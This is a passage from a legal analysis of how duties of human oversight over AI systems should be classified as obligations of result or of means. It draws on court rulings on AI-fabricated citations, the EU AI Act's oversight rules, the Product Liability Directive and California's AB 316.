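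In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) avoid the question of what an AI system intended by proposing objective standards of behaviour and placing responsibility on the people and companies that design and use the systems. This approach suits negligence and product safety, but the law on commanders is harder to adapt. In *Mind the Gap*, a report on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that command responsibility presupposes a crime by a subordinate. A weapon cannot form the intention that a war crime requires, and a commander cannot punish it afterwards. If a fully autonomous weapon killed civilians, article 28 of the Rome Statute might therefore not apply, however careless the commander had been.

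Supervisors of people also rely on those people having something to lose. Soldiers fear courts martial, and employees want to keep their jobs. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work well for AI agents that act very fast, on a large scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. The *Morpheus* parents could rely on a simple prohibition because judges know roughly how a normal thirteen-year-old responds to one. Nobody has comparable experience with a new AI system, and an update can make earlier experience out of date.

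Scale also weakens the insurance argument. The 10,000 families can share their losses cheaply because their children have accidents at different times. If 10,000 carts run the same software, one faulty update could cause thousands of collisions in a morning, and an insurer would need much larger reserves to cover them. Strict liability for the hospital may still be right, but its premium would be less predictable than a family's €30.

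Other differences favour a stricter duty. Unlike a parent sending a child out on a bicycle, a provider can first test a cart's software on a thousand simulated road junctions. If it has kept adequate records, it can also replay a journey to see whether an earlier warning would have stopped the cart. French judges stopped asking whether Sébastien's father had supervised him properly partly because such questions had become so hard to answer. With an AI system, the provider's files may contain the answer, but the visitor would have trouble getting access to them.

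## Which oversight tasks can carry an obligation of result

Even if the visitor obtains the provider's files, he can use them against the technician only if he knows what she was supposed to do, and "overseeing the carts" is too vague a description of her duties. On an ordinary shift she watches screens, presses the stop control when an alarm sounds, reads logs, reports incidents and decides when a cart's behavior is odd enough to call the provider. The logs will show whether she pressed the control, but not whether she should have noticed in March that the carts were getting slightly worse at corners.

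These tasks need not all carry the same kind of duty. UNIDROIT (2004), the institute that publishes the model contract rules, gives the example of a firm that repairs a defective machine. The firm may owe only its best efforts on the repair in general, but a specific result in replacing certain spare parts. Similarly, a surgeon owes care but must operate on the correct knee. Colson explains that a lawyer owes only care in defending a client, because nobody can be sure of winning, but that a Liège court in 2009 treated meeting deadlines as an obligation of result.

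### The tests for classifying a duty

Article 5.1.5 of the UNIDROIT Principles (UNIDROIT, 2016) lists four factors for judges and arbitrators to consider, including the contract's wording. A builder who undertakes that a warehouse "will be completed before 31 December" owes a result, whereas one who undertakes "to try" to finish by then owes effort. By this test, a job description that tells the technician to "ensure the safety of the carts" makes her owe a result. But managers seldom choose such verbs with the law of obligations in mind, so the wording is weak evidence of what she agreed to.

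An unusually high price also suggests that the seller promised a result, and payment that depends on success or a penalty for failure may suggest the same. The technician earns a flat hourly wage, which suggests that the technician did not promise a result.

UNIDROIT illustrates the degree of risk with a space agency whose past launches failed 22% of the time, so nobody can expect it to guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit. But a supplier who agrees to deliver 20 tons of steel on 30 June must deliver it. The last factor is the other party's influence over the outcome. A company that trains another firm's engineers cannot promise that they will master a new chemical process, because that depends partly on whether they turn up and pay attention. The hospital has a lot of influence over the technician's work, since it decides how many carts she watches and maintains the link to the stop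 control.

The risk test doesn't specify how many attempts to count. The technician is about as likely to catch a single dangerous error as a supplier is to deliver steel, but she is far less likely to catch every dangerous error in a year than a satellite launch is to succeed. A court should therefore consider how often she has to perform a task.

Colson's list of tests is longer. Judges look first at what the legislature and the parties intended, and then at several other criteria:

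- If chance plays a large part in the outcome, the duty is probably one of means.
- A carrier owes a result to a passenger who merely sits there, but only care to one who takes an active part.
- Courts more readily hold professionals to a result.
- It matters which side is able to prove that performance failed.
- Some mistakes are so serious that courts treat avoiding them as a result, such as leaving a medical instrument inside a patient.
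- A duty whose breach can cause bodily injury is more likely to be one of result.

These criteria can conflict. The technician is paid for her work and a mistake can break someone's wrist, which favours a duty of result, but preventing a collision depends partly on chance. Doctors are in the same position and generally owe only care, so chance seems to outweigh professional status and the risk of injury. In 2023 the Belgian Court of Cassation even rejected a complaint against judges who had classed the duty to use safe medical devices as one of result solely because it did not depend on chance, without examining what the parties intended.

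For each oversight task, then, the most useful question is how much chance remains once the overseer has done everything the task requires.

### Invented citations in court filings

When a lawyer checks whether a case cited in an AI-drafted court filing exists, the outcome depends very little on chance. She looks it up in a reliable database, and it is either there or not. Courts had many occasions in 2025 to explain what they expect of lawyers who skip this step.

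In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales ruled on two such cases together, *Ayinde v Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. A barrister in the first had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a claim for £89.4 million, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools. The judges held that lawyers have a professional duty to check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, and that the duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research. If each look-up took two minutes, checking all 45 authorities would have taken an hour and a half.

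In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeal court held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. In that case, 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. He had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve them, and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors, but he had not read the cases. The court fined him $10,000 but refused to award his opponents their legal fees, partly because they had not alerted it to the fabrications.

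None of these judges used the civil-law labels. They required lawyers to carry out a check, and a lawyer who does so will almost never file an invented case. It is therefore fair to hold her to the result, even though a duty to check sounds like a duty of effort. The rulings do not settle what would happen if a lawyer relied on a reputable database that listed an invented case by mistake. She would have a decent argument that the cause was external.

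The sanctions still depended on fault. The English judges referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings, and they accepted that the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had not known that the citations were false. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case over two motions with invented citations, although only one of the lawyers had used ChatGPT. She did not sanction their law firm, because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent this. She thus held the lawyers responsible for the motions to something close to an obligation of result, but required only reasonable efforts from the firm that supervised them.

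Whether a real case supports a lawyer's argument is often a matter of judgement, and two competent lawyers may disagree. She therefore can't owe an obligation of result on that question, only a duty to take care.

### A tumour only the AI can detect

Suppose an AI system marks a spot on a scan as an early tumour, but the radiologist who has to confirm it sees only normal tissue. Looking harder will not help her. She can order more tests, but a biopsy may miss a tumour nobody can see, and waiting six months for it to grow would lose the benefit of finding it early. If the system misses a tumour that no human could have seen, she will have no reason to order tests. It would therefore be unreasonable to hold her to an obligation of result, which would require her answer to be correct.

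Under French law, a doctor in private practice is liable for a missed cancer only if the patient proves a fault, such as checking an AI system's negative result too lightly, so the doctor has no obligation of result (Leduc, 2025, *L'I.A et la responsabilité civile*). Leduc expects fault to be hard to prove, because the more reliable the system is in general, the less willing a judge will be to find fault with a doctor who followed it.

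This is fair to the radiologist, but if a prudent radiologist would nearly always accept the system's answer, her signature adds very little safety. A hospital that then counts her signature as an independent check is misleading its patients. It would be better to define her task as something she can do, such as comparing the system's answer with the patient's history and deciding on further tests.

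Some parts of a radiologist's job can carry an obligation of result, even though she cannot ensure that the diagnosis is right. Under the French Public Health Code, a professional who uses an AI system must make sure that the patient has been told about it, which the radiologist can do. Leduc treats a failure to do so as a fault in itself.

### Stop controls, deadlines and slow drift

Pressing a working stop control when an alarm sounds looks like an easy case for an obligation of result. A technician is at her post, the trigger is clear, and a log records the time of the press to a fraction of a second. She would be obliged to press the control within a set time, but not to ensure that a moving cart stops before it reaches a visitor, since that also depends on the cart's speed and brakes.

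However, an overseer who hears 20 alarms a shift and works 250 shifts a year will miss about five alarms a year even if she responds in time to 99.9% of them. Some of these misses may not be her fault, for example if two alarms sound at once or a colleague collapses beside her. An attenuated obligation of result therefore seems the best fit. Under it, a missed alarm counts against her unless she shows that she was not at fault, and the burden of proof falls on her because she is usually the person who knows why she did not respond.

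If every alarm calls for a stop, the alarm could stop the cart automatically, and the hospital would not need her to press the button. The reason for having a person press it weakens as the rule for pressing it becomes clearer. The usual reason for involving a person is that some alarms are false and stopping a cart in front of the operating theatres causes problems too. But then her task is to judge which alarms are genuine, and that is a matter of care.

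A late stop also raises a question about causation. In an example Leduc discusses, an AI irrigation system floods several fields, and the farmer fails to stop it before his crops are ruined. The manufacturer might argue that the farmer was partly to blame. Leduc doubts that this would reduce his compensation, because French courts count the fault of a defective product's victim only if it helped cause the initial damage, not if it made the damage worse. That rule protects victims, so it would not excuse the technician for a late stop that injured someone else. But it reflects the fact that the person at the stop control seldom starts the harm.

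Reporting an incident by a deadline resembles meeting a lawyer's procedural deadlines and can carry an obligation of result for the same reason. That obligation can begin only once the overseer knows about the incident. Detecting incidents must remain a duty of care, because otherwise an overseer could avoid the reporting deadline by not looking for them.

It is much harder to notice a slow drift across thousands of an agent's actions, such as a secretary agent gradually turning away more students. Suppose an agent's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and its overseer reads a random sample of 100 actions each week. On average, she will find one error a week before the change and two after it. If she investigates whenever she finds four or more, she will raise a false alarm about once a year and have only a 14% chance of catching the change in any given week, so she would need about five weeks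 to have an even chance of catching it. If she read 1,000 actions a week and investigated at 17 or more errors, her weekly chance would rise to about 78%, with slightly more false alarms.

These figures also assume that she recognises every error she reads, but each refusal may look reasonable by itself. She can therefore owe only care in noticing drift. She can owe a result in reading the 100 actions and recording what she finds, if the hospital gives her the time.

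Leduc's account of investment advisers supports this division. An adviser who uses AI owes clients effort, not profits, so a client who loses money has to prove a fault. The client might show that the adviser checked a risky recommendation too little, or didn't install the "circuit breakers" that algorithmic trading requires for sudden falls in prices. People can disagree about how much checking was enough, but anyone can establish whether a circuit breaker was installed.

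### Matching duties to tasks

The table applies these tests to the main examples. The last column lists the duties an individual overseer could fairly bear, assuming she has the time, training and equipment for the task.

| Task | Overseer's control | How easily others can verify it | Fitting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that a cited case exists | Almost complete | Anyone can look it up in minutes | Result |
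| Judging whether the case supports the argument | Considerable, but it depends on judgement | Competent lawyers may disagree | Means |
| Filing an incident report by a deadline, once she knows of the incident | Almost complete | The filing date shows it | Result |
| Pressing a working stop control when an alarm sounds | High for one alarm, lower for thousands | The log shows it | Attenuated result |
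| Reading an agreed sample of an agent's actions | High | Access records and her notes show most of it | Result |
| Noticing a slow drift in those actions | Partial | Clear only in hindsight, if at all | Means |
| Confirming a tumour that only the AI can detect | Very little | Only later tests can show it, and not always | Means, limited to sensible follow-up |
| Preventing every collision | Partial | Obvious when one happens | Means |

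As the last row shows, ease of verification is not enough for a duty of result. "No collisions" is easy to verify, since everyone can see when a cart has hit a visitor, but the overseer does not control whether that happens.

When an overseer has to read a sample of entries, the access records can show that she opened 100 of them, but not that she thought about them. An obligation of result can therefore cover opening the entries, while her attention to them remains subject to an obligation of means.

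### When everyone does their part and someone is still hurt

A critic could object that dividing oversight into tasks makes it too easy for everyone to avoid blame. The technician answered every alarm, the maintenance team inspected the brakes on schedule, and the provider ran its tests, but a cart still broke the visitor's wrist. They had all completed their checklists, but no checklist included comparing the alarm thresholds with the new floor polish, which turned out to be the cause.

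Even careful people sometimes fail, whatever their duty of care, but the gap between the lists is a more specific problem. UNIDROIT's example of a repair firm suggests how to avoid it. The firm's promise to replace certain parts adds to its general duty to use its best efforts, and it could not defend a botched repair by pointing out that the parts were new. Likewise, the technician's specific tasks should add to a general duty of care. If she sees a cart skidding on the polish, she has to act even though no list mentions polish.

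Under the general duty, the visitor still gets no compensation if everyone was careful. French law can also deny him compensation when somebody was careless. According to Leduc, if one of several identified people committed the fault but the victim cannot show which one, the courts will not hold them all liable. They are more generous to victims where liability does not depend on fault. In Leduc's example, an elderly man owns two defective care robots, and one of them injures him. If he cannot prove which one, he can still claim the full amount from either manufacturer.

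Someone should probably be liable for the outcome as a whole, but not the technician. French public hospitals already have this kind of liability. Under the case law of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, they must compensate patients harmed by the failure of medical equipment even if the hospital was not at fault. The doctor can owe a duty of care in using the equipment, while the hospital is liable if it fails. This only partly closes the gap, because the patient still has to prove that the equipment failed, and a diagnostic system can give a wrong answer while working normally.

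Leduc cites Samir Mérabet, a French jurist who has proposed liability for any bodily or psychological injury that an AI system causes, whether or not the system malfunctioned. Mérabet would exclude other kinds of loss to keep the scheme affordable. The proposal would cover the visitor's wrist injury, but not the harm to a collaborator whose confidential draft an agent had leaked, unless the leak caused him psychological harm.

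### Whether easily checked tasks crowd out the rest

Splitting oversight into tasks may also change how overseers spend their time. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong incentives for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may neglect what the tests leave out.

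Duties of result create this kind of incentive. Suppose an overseer has 60 items to verify in an eight-hour shift, at six minutes each. That takes six hours and leaves two to look for drift. If her manager adds 15 items, she has half an hour left for drift. She will verify every item, because each omission would be an automatic breach, while it would be hard to prove that she had looked for drift too briefly. The carts would be less safe even though the hospital's compliance figures were excellent.

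This serious objection probably justifies keeping the number of result duties small. Software should do the checks it can do conclusively, such as matching citations against a database, and the overseer can then owe a result only for the citations the software flags. The employer should also have to show that the remaining tasks fit into the shift. Setting aside fixed hours for reading logs would also help, although an overseer can spend those hours looking at the screen without reading.

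But some obligations of result should remain. Invented citations reached courts because lawyers skipped an easy check that was plainly worth doing. When a task is important and easy to verify, an obligation of result encourages people to do it properly.

### Whether the AI's unpredictability is an outside cause

Anyone who owes a result and fails to achieve it will look for an outside cause, most obviously the AI system itself. The hospital could argue that the cart chose to turn left, that nobody programmed or foresaw that choice, and that the turn was therefore force majeure.

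There is little French authority on this. Cour d'appel de Paris' *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA* (2025), a guidance note for practitioners, acknowledges that there is no settled case law on losses from the use of AI. The ruling most helpful to defendants dates from 2013. Google's search engine had suggested the word *escroc* (crook) beside an insurance company's name. As Leduc recounts, the Cour de cassation rejected the company's claim because the suggestion came from an automatic process with random results, so Google had not intended to express it. But the case concerned insult and defamation, where intention matters, whereas a person who has an obligation of result is liable whatever they intended.

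Leduc argues that an AI system's autonomy does not rule out liability. The system can make choices that nobody determined in advance, but only because people designed it to, and they may have chosen poor data or trained it badly. He makes this point about fault, but it is also a good reason not to treat the system's behaviour as an outside event for the company that built it or the hospital that put it in the corridor. He also wants the law to adapt the excuses it allows, so that defendants cannot escape liability too easily by blaming what a system learned on its own after release. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, does this for manufacturers, who will not be able to argue that a defect arose after the sale if it came from software still under their control.

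In 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. The proposal, which never became law, let operators plead force majeure but expressly barred them from arguing that an autonomous activity of the system had caused the harm. In *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, the Quebec jurist Vermeys (2018) accepts that the existing rules on liability for things necessarily apply to autonomous agents, but considers them poorly suited to the agents' independence and unpredictability.

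The tests for classifying duties suggest a further reason to reject the excuse. Unpredictability is a form of chance, and chance is the main reason for limiting a duty to reasonable effort. The space agency does not need force majeure when a rocket fails, because with a 22% failure rate it never promised success. If it had promised success at a suitable price, it could hardly plead that rockets sometimes fail. Likewise, a hospital that promises a result knowing that its carts sometimes make odd turns has accepted that risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular turn.

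The excuse of an unforeseeable event is even weaker for tasks that exist to catch the AI's errors. A lawyer checks citations because language models invent them, so she cannot call an invented citation unforeseeable.

The system's behaviour can be an outside cause for the technician. If a software fault triggers 30 alarms in ten seconds, she cannot answer them all, and she neither chose the software nor can change it. The same fault would not be an outside cause for the hospital, which chose the system, or for the provider, which wrote the software. A court therefore has to establish whose duty it is considering before it can decide whether an event was an outside cause.

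Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The section comes from a bill, AB 316. Its author, Maggy Krell, said in a statement published by her office that it would help ensure accountability when AI causes harm (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

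The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban in AB 316 "narrow but targeted", which seems right. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The state Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available (California Legislature, 2025). AB 316 also does not create an obligation of result. California's general rule still makes people liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, so a visitor who relies on that rule must prove carelessness.

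The distinction in AB 316 may be hard to apply. The hospital cannot argue that the cart acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the left turn, which is nearly the same argument. The second argument, however, requires evidence. The hospital would have to explain what it knew about how the carts behaved at corners, what tests it had asked for and why the turn was still a surprise. If its technician had reported two similar turns the month before, the argument would probably fail.

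## What current law asks of overseers, deployers and providers

California's AB 316 removes one excuse, but a visitor still has to establish what the hospital, the provider and the technician owed him. In Europe, the most detailed rules on these duties are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets requirements for AI systems according to the risks of their use. Its rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under one of the laws in Annex I. Medical devices are an example.

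### When the duties begin and which machines they cover

None of the oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards will not move them.

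Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the rules start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that sells one unit before the rules start can keep selling the same design for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The hospital's delivery carts are a special case because they are probably machinery. The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to a list of laws covering products to which almost none of the AI Act applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalents of the Act's design requirements, including the one on human oversight, into the machinery rules by August 2028. It does not have to copy Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. The provider will therefore have to build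 carts that a person can oversee, but the hospital will have no duty under the AI Act to put a trained person in charge of them. The hospital will still have its ordinary duties under workplace safety law.

A medical device is a better example for the Act itself. Suppose an AI system adjusts the insulin pumps of patients on a ward while a nurse oversees it from a screen.

### What providers have to build

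Under Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must "aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. Together they have to enable the overseer, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

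- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says or does
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override it
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, makes the provider responsible for ensuring that its system meets these requirements.

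"Effectively" can mean that a suitable person who follows the instructions is able to oversee the system. It cannot mean that oversight will always succeed, because the provider does not control how alert the nurse is on a given night, and Article 14 mentions only an aim. Whether a suitable person can oversee the system depends mainly on its design, which the provider controls almost completely and can test with nurses before selling it. By the usual tests for classifying duties, this points to an obligation of result. However hard its engineers worked, the provider has breached its duty if pressing "stop" cuts off a patient's insulin altogether when the safe state would have been a low fixed dose.

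This reading holds despite qualifications in the text that suggest a duty of effort. Measures must be "appropriate and proportionate", and the provider must build them in only "when technically feasible". The feasibility condition limits only what the provider must build in. A provider that cannot build in a measure can ask the deployer to take one, but if neither kind of measure would make the system overseeable, the requirement of effective oversight is still not met. Proportionality lowers the standard for less dangerous systems, but it does not excuse a provider that falls below the lower standard.

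A more serious problem is that nobody has specified the result. Suppose the provider tests trained nurses on a simulated ward, and they catch 95% of dangerous dosing errors when watching eight patients but only 60% when watching 24. The Act contains no figure for judging whether either rate is good enough. The provider can reasonably maintain that the system is overseeable as sold if its instructions set a limit of eight patients, but probably not if they set no limit and wards commonly give one nurse 24.

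The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, but the Omnibus also calls for guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which may eventually help. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments.

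Article 14 is therefore best read as an obligation of result about capability. But until someone sets the threshold, a judge would probably have to ask what a competent provider could have achieved, which looks much like a standard of reasonable effort.

### Two people for one match

Article 14(5) sets a more definite requirement for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a camera network that matches faces in a crowd to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to recital 73 of the Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

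The requirement that two people confirm a match before the police stop someone is an obligation of result, but the required result is only that the procedure is followed. Nobody guarantees that the match is correct, and two careful checkers can both be wrong about a blurred photograph.

The word "separately" is important here. Suppose a system produces 200 false matches a year and each checker wrongly confirms 10% of them. One checker would let through 20, while two who make their mistakes independently would let through two. If the second checker can see the first one's answers and repeats half of her mistakes, they would let through ten, although each match would still have two confirmations on record.

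The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do great harm in these areas, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

### What deployers have to do

The deployer has both obligations of means and obligations of result. Under Article 26, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. It must also monitor how the system operates. Both are mainly obligations of means, since a hospital that trained its staff properly and checked on them has taken appropriate measures even if a nurse once ignores the instructions.

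The duty to choose the overseer is stricter. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Trying to find such people is not enough. If a nurse can't override a dose without permission from a consultant who is asleep, she lacks the authority, and the hospital's good intentions are no defence.

The European Union's Omnibus gives some support to this strict reading. It rewrote Article 4 of the Act, on "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of these skills, but the article expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level in any individual. This is an almost textbook obligation of means. The legislators added no similar wording to Article 26. If a nurse takes a good two-day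 course and still fails the final exercise, the hospital may have complied with Article 4, but it should not leave her in charge of the pumps.

A hospital decides whom to put on the ward and when, so chance plays little part in whether it does so properly. Competence is still a matter of degree, and Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources. A court would presumably allow some latitude about how much training was "necessary".

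Several other duties are clearly obligations of result. The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. It must tell workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at their workplace. For many Annex III systems, it must also tell people that the system helps make decisions about them.

Once the hospital has identified a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If a deployer has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must also report this without undue delay and suspend use. This second duty makes it harder to avoid reporting by not looking for incidents, because a hospital with six complaints about overdoses in its files has such a reason even if no manager has read them.

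### What the individual overseer owes

These articles require others to equip the overseer. Article 14 lists what she must be able to do but does not require her to do it, and Article 26 sets out how the hospital must choose her but gives her no duties. The penalties apply to "operators", a term that includes providers and deployers but not their employees. A nurse who sleeps through her shift has therefore not broken the AI Act, although the hospital may have if it left her without relief for sixteen hours.

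People who work for themselves may be both deployer and overseer. If a radiologist with her own practice is both, she has to make sure that she is competent and keep the logs herself.

An employee's contract, the rules of her profession and national law create her duties and can also limit them. Belgium's Employment Contracts Act of 1978, for instance, makes an employee liable for damage she causes at work only in cases of fraud, serious fault, or slight fault that is habitual rather than accidental. On Colson's scale, this is less than an ordinary obligation of means. The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves room for such protection by letting member states keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers where employers use AI.

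The Act imposes no duties on individual overseers, which has advantages. Regulating the organisation makes sense because it sets the staffing and buys the equipment. A statutory duty on the nurse could also have turned her into the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. But an employer can still write "ensures that no patient receives a wrong dose" into her job description. If the hospital then blames her for an error, she can ask whether she had the training, authority and support that Article 26 requires. The article does not entitle her to refuse the job description, however.

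### Automation bias and the split between provider and deployer

The duty about automation bias is the hardest to classify. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, but it does not explicitly require anyone to reduce it.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the law divides duties between provider and deployer in a way that does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but psychologists also link the bias to tiredness, workload, training, accountability for decisions, and the social environment at work. The deployer has much more influence over these factors, yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Even if the provider puts an excellent warning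 on the pump screen, a nurse with 24 patients may still click "accept" because there is no time to do anything else.

They propose reading the two articles together. If overseers need "necessary" competence and support, and the legislators thought automation bias important enough to name, then deployers should also have to make overseers aware of it, to the extent that deployers control its causes. This is plausible, but it goes beyond the text. Reducing a nurse's workload may make her less biased without making her more aware of bias, so a duty to enable awareness would not cover the most useful thing a hospital could do.

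Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider has to find out whether its warnings work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They reject reading the duty as a mere notification requirement, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. In their view, if automation bias occurs, that could be evidence that the warnings did not work.

Over-reliance does not always mean that the provider failed to enable awareness. People can know that they tend to trust a machine too much and do it anyway, just as drivers who know that phones are distracting still look at them. If a court treated every case of over-reliance as proof of such a failure, it would turn a modest duty to inform into an obligation of result for the nurse's state of mind, which the provider only partly controls.

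Automation bias is also hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision rarely shows it, because psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions, often in experiments. To take an invented example, suppose one nurse in five relies on the system too much and misses 40% of its errors, while the others miss 10%. If all we know about a nurse is that she missed one error, there is a 50% chance that she is over-reliant. If she missed four errors out of ten, the chance is about 85%. A court hearing one patient's claim will often have evidence of only one error.

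Repeating the whole oversight process as an experiment after an accident would usually cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses. These experts could look at what the overseers had been told about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention, such as a nurse approving 40 dose changes in 40 seconds.

People may disagree about whether an overseer made a mistake. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a recruitment system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. An overseer who lets the list stand may have trusted the system too much, or she may have judged that a difference of one person in such a small group is not unfair. EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's percentage.

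A provider might also err in the opposite direction and, to protect itself, design the system so that overseers reject its advice too often. The deployer and the people affected would suffer from the extra errors. If the insulin system is right and the nurse overrides it out of suspicion, the patient gets the wrong dose.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the duty develops as psychologists learn more. This seems sensible, because it would give both firms something concrete to follow. But it would not help with systems outside the high-risk category. A provider can exempt some Annex III systems by its own assessment, including certain systems that only support a human decision, even though people may follow the advice of such systems too readily.

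Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the Act and still be making automated decisions, which the EU's data protection regulation generally prohibits. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether a lender's decision depended decisively on an automated credit score, even though a person formally made the decision.

### Who has to compensate the victim

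The AI Act does not give an injured patient or visitor a claim for damages. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have kept liability based on fault, but let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. A typical defendant would have been a hospital that had ignored the provider's instructions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Claims against deployers for carelessness therefore still depend on national law.

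The new Product Liability Directive is law, and member states have to transpose it by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software as a product, so the provider of an AI system can be a manufacturer. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The provider therefore has an obligation of result, but only to supply a product that is safe enough, which does not mean preventing every accident.

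The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 of the Directive helps with presumptions, which the manufacturer can rebut. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
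- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume the causal link. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

These rules would help the visitor a great deal if the cart's left turn remained unexplained. He would still have to prove that the technician was careless, but in a claim against the provider he could argue that a delivery cart that swerves into a person in an ordinary corridor has obviously malfunctioned. If the court agreed, the provider would have to show that the cart was not defective, and it would lose if it had no other explanation for the turn.

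Once Article 14 applies, the second presumption may let a patient establish that the pumps were defective by showing that a nurse could not effectively oversee them, provided that better oversight was meant to prevent that kind of injury. A design requirement that only regulators can enforce directly would then help a private claimant seek compensation.

The manufacturer cannot defend itself by proving that it was careful, but it does have a limited set of defences. It can argue, in restricted circumstances, that the defect arose after the sale. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this second defence.

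Article 13 of the Directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability to the victim because a third party, such as the overseer, contributed to the damage through an act or omission. If a defect sent the cart into the corridor and the technician was slow to stop it, the provider still owes the visitor full compensation. National law determines whether the provider can recover part of that from the hospital or the technician.

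The Directive leaves large gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, some damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. If an agent leaked a collaborator's confidential draft, the collaborator would usually get no compensation under the Directive. The Directive also doesn't make the hospital liable merely for using a defective system. And if a patient was hurt by a system that was as safe as people could expect, the system is not defective and the patient has to seek compensation under other rules.

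### Drivers who no longer drive

Legislators have been more specific about road vehicles. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres from outside the vehicle.

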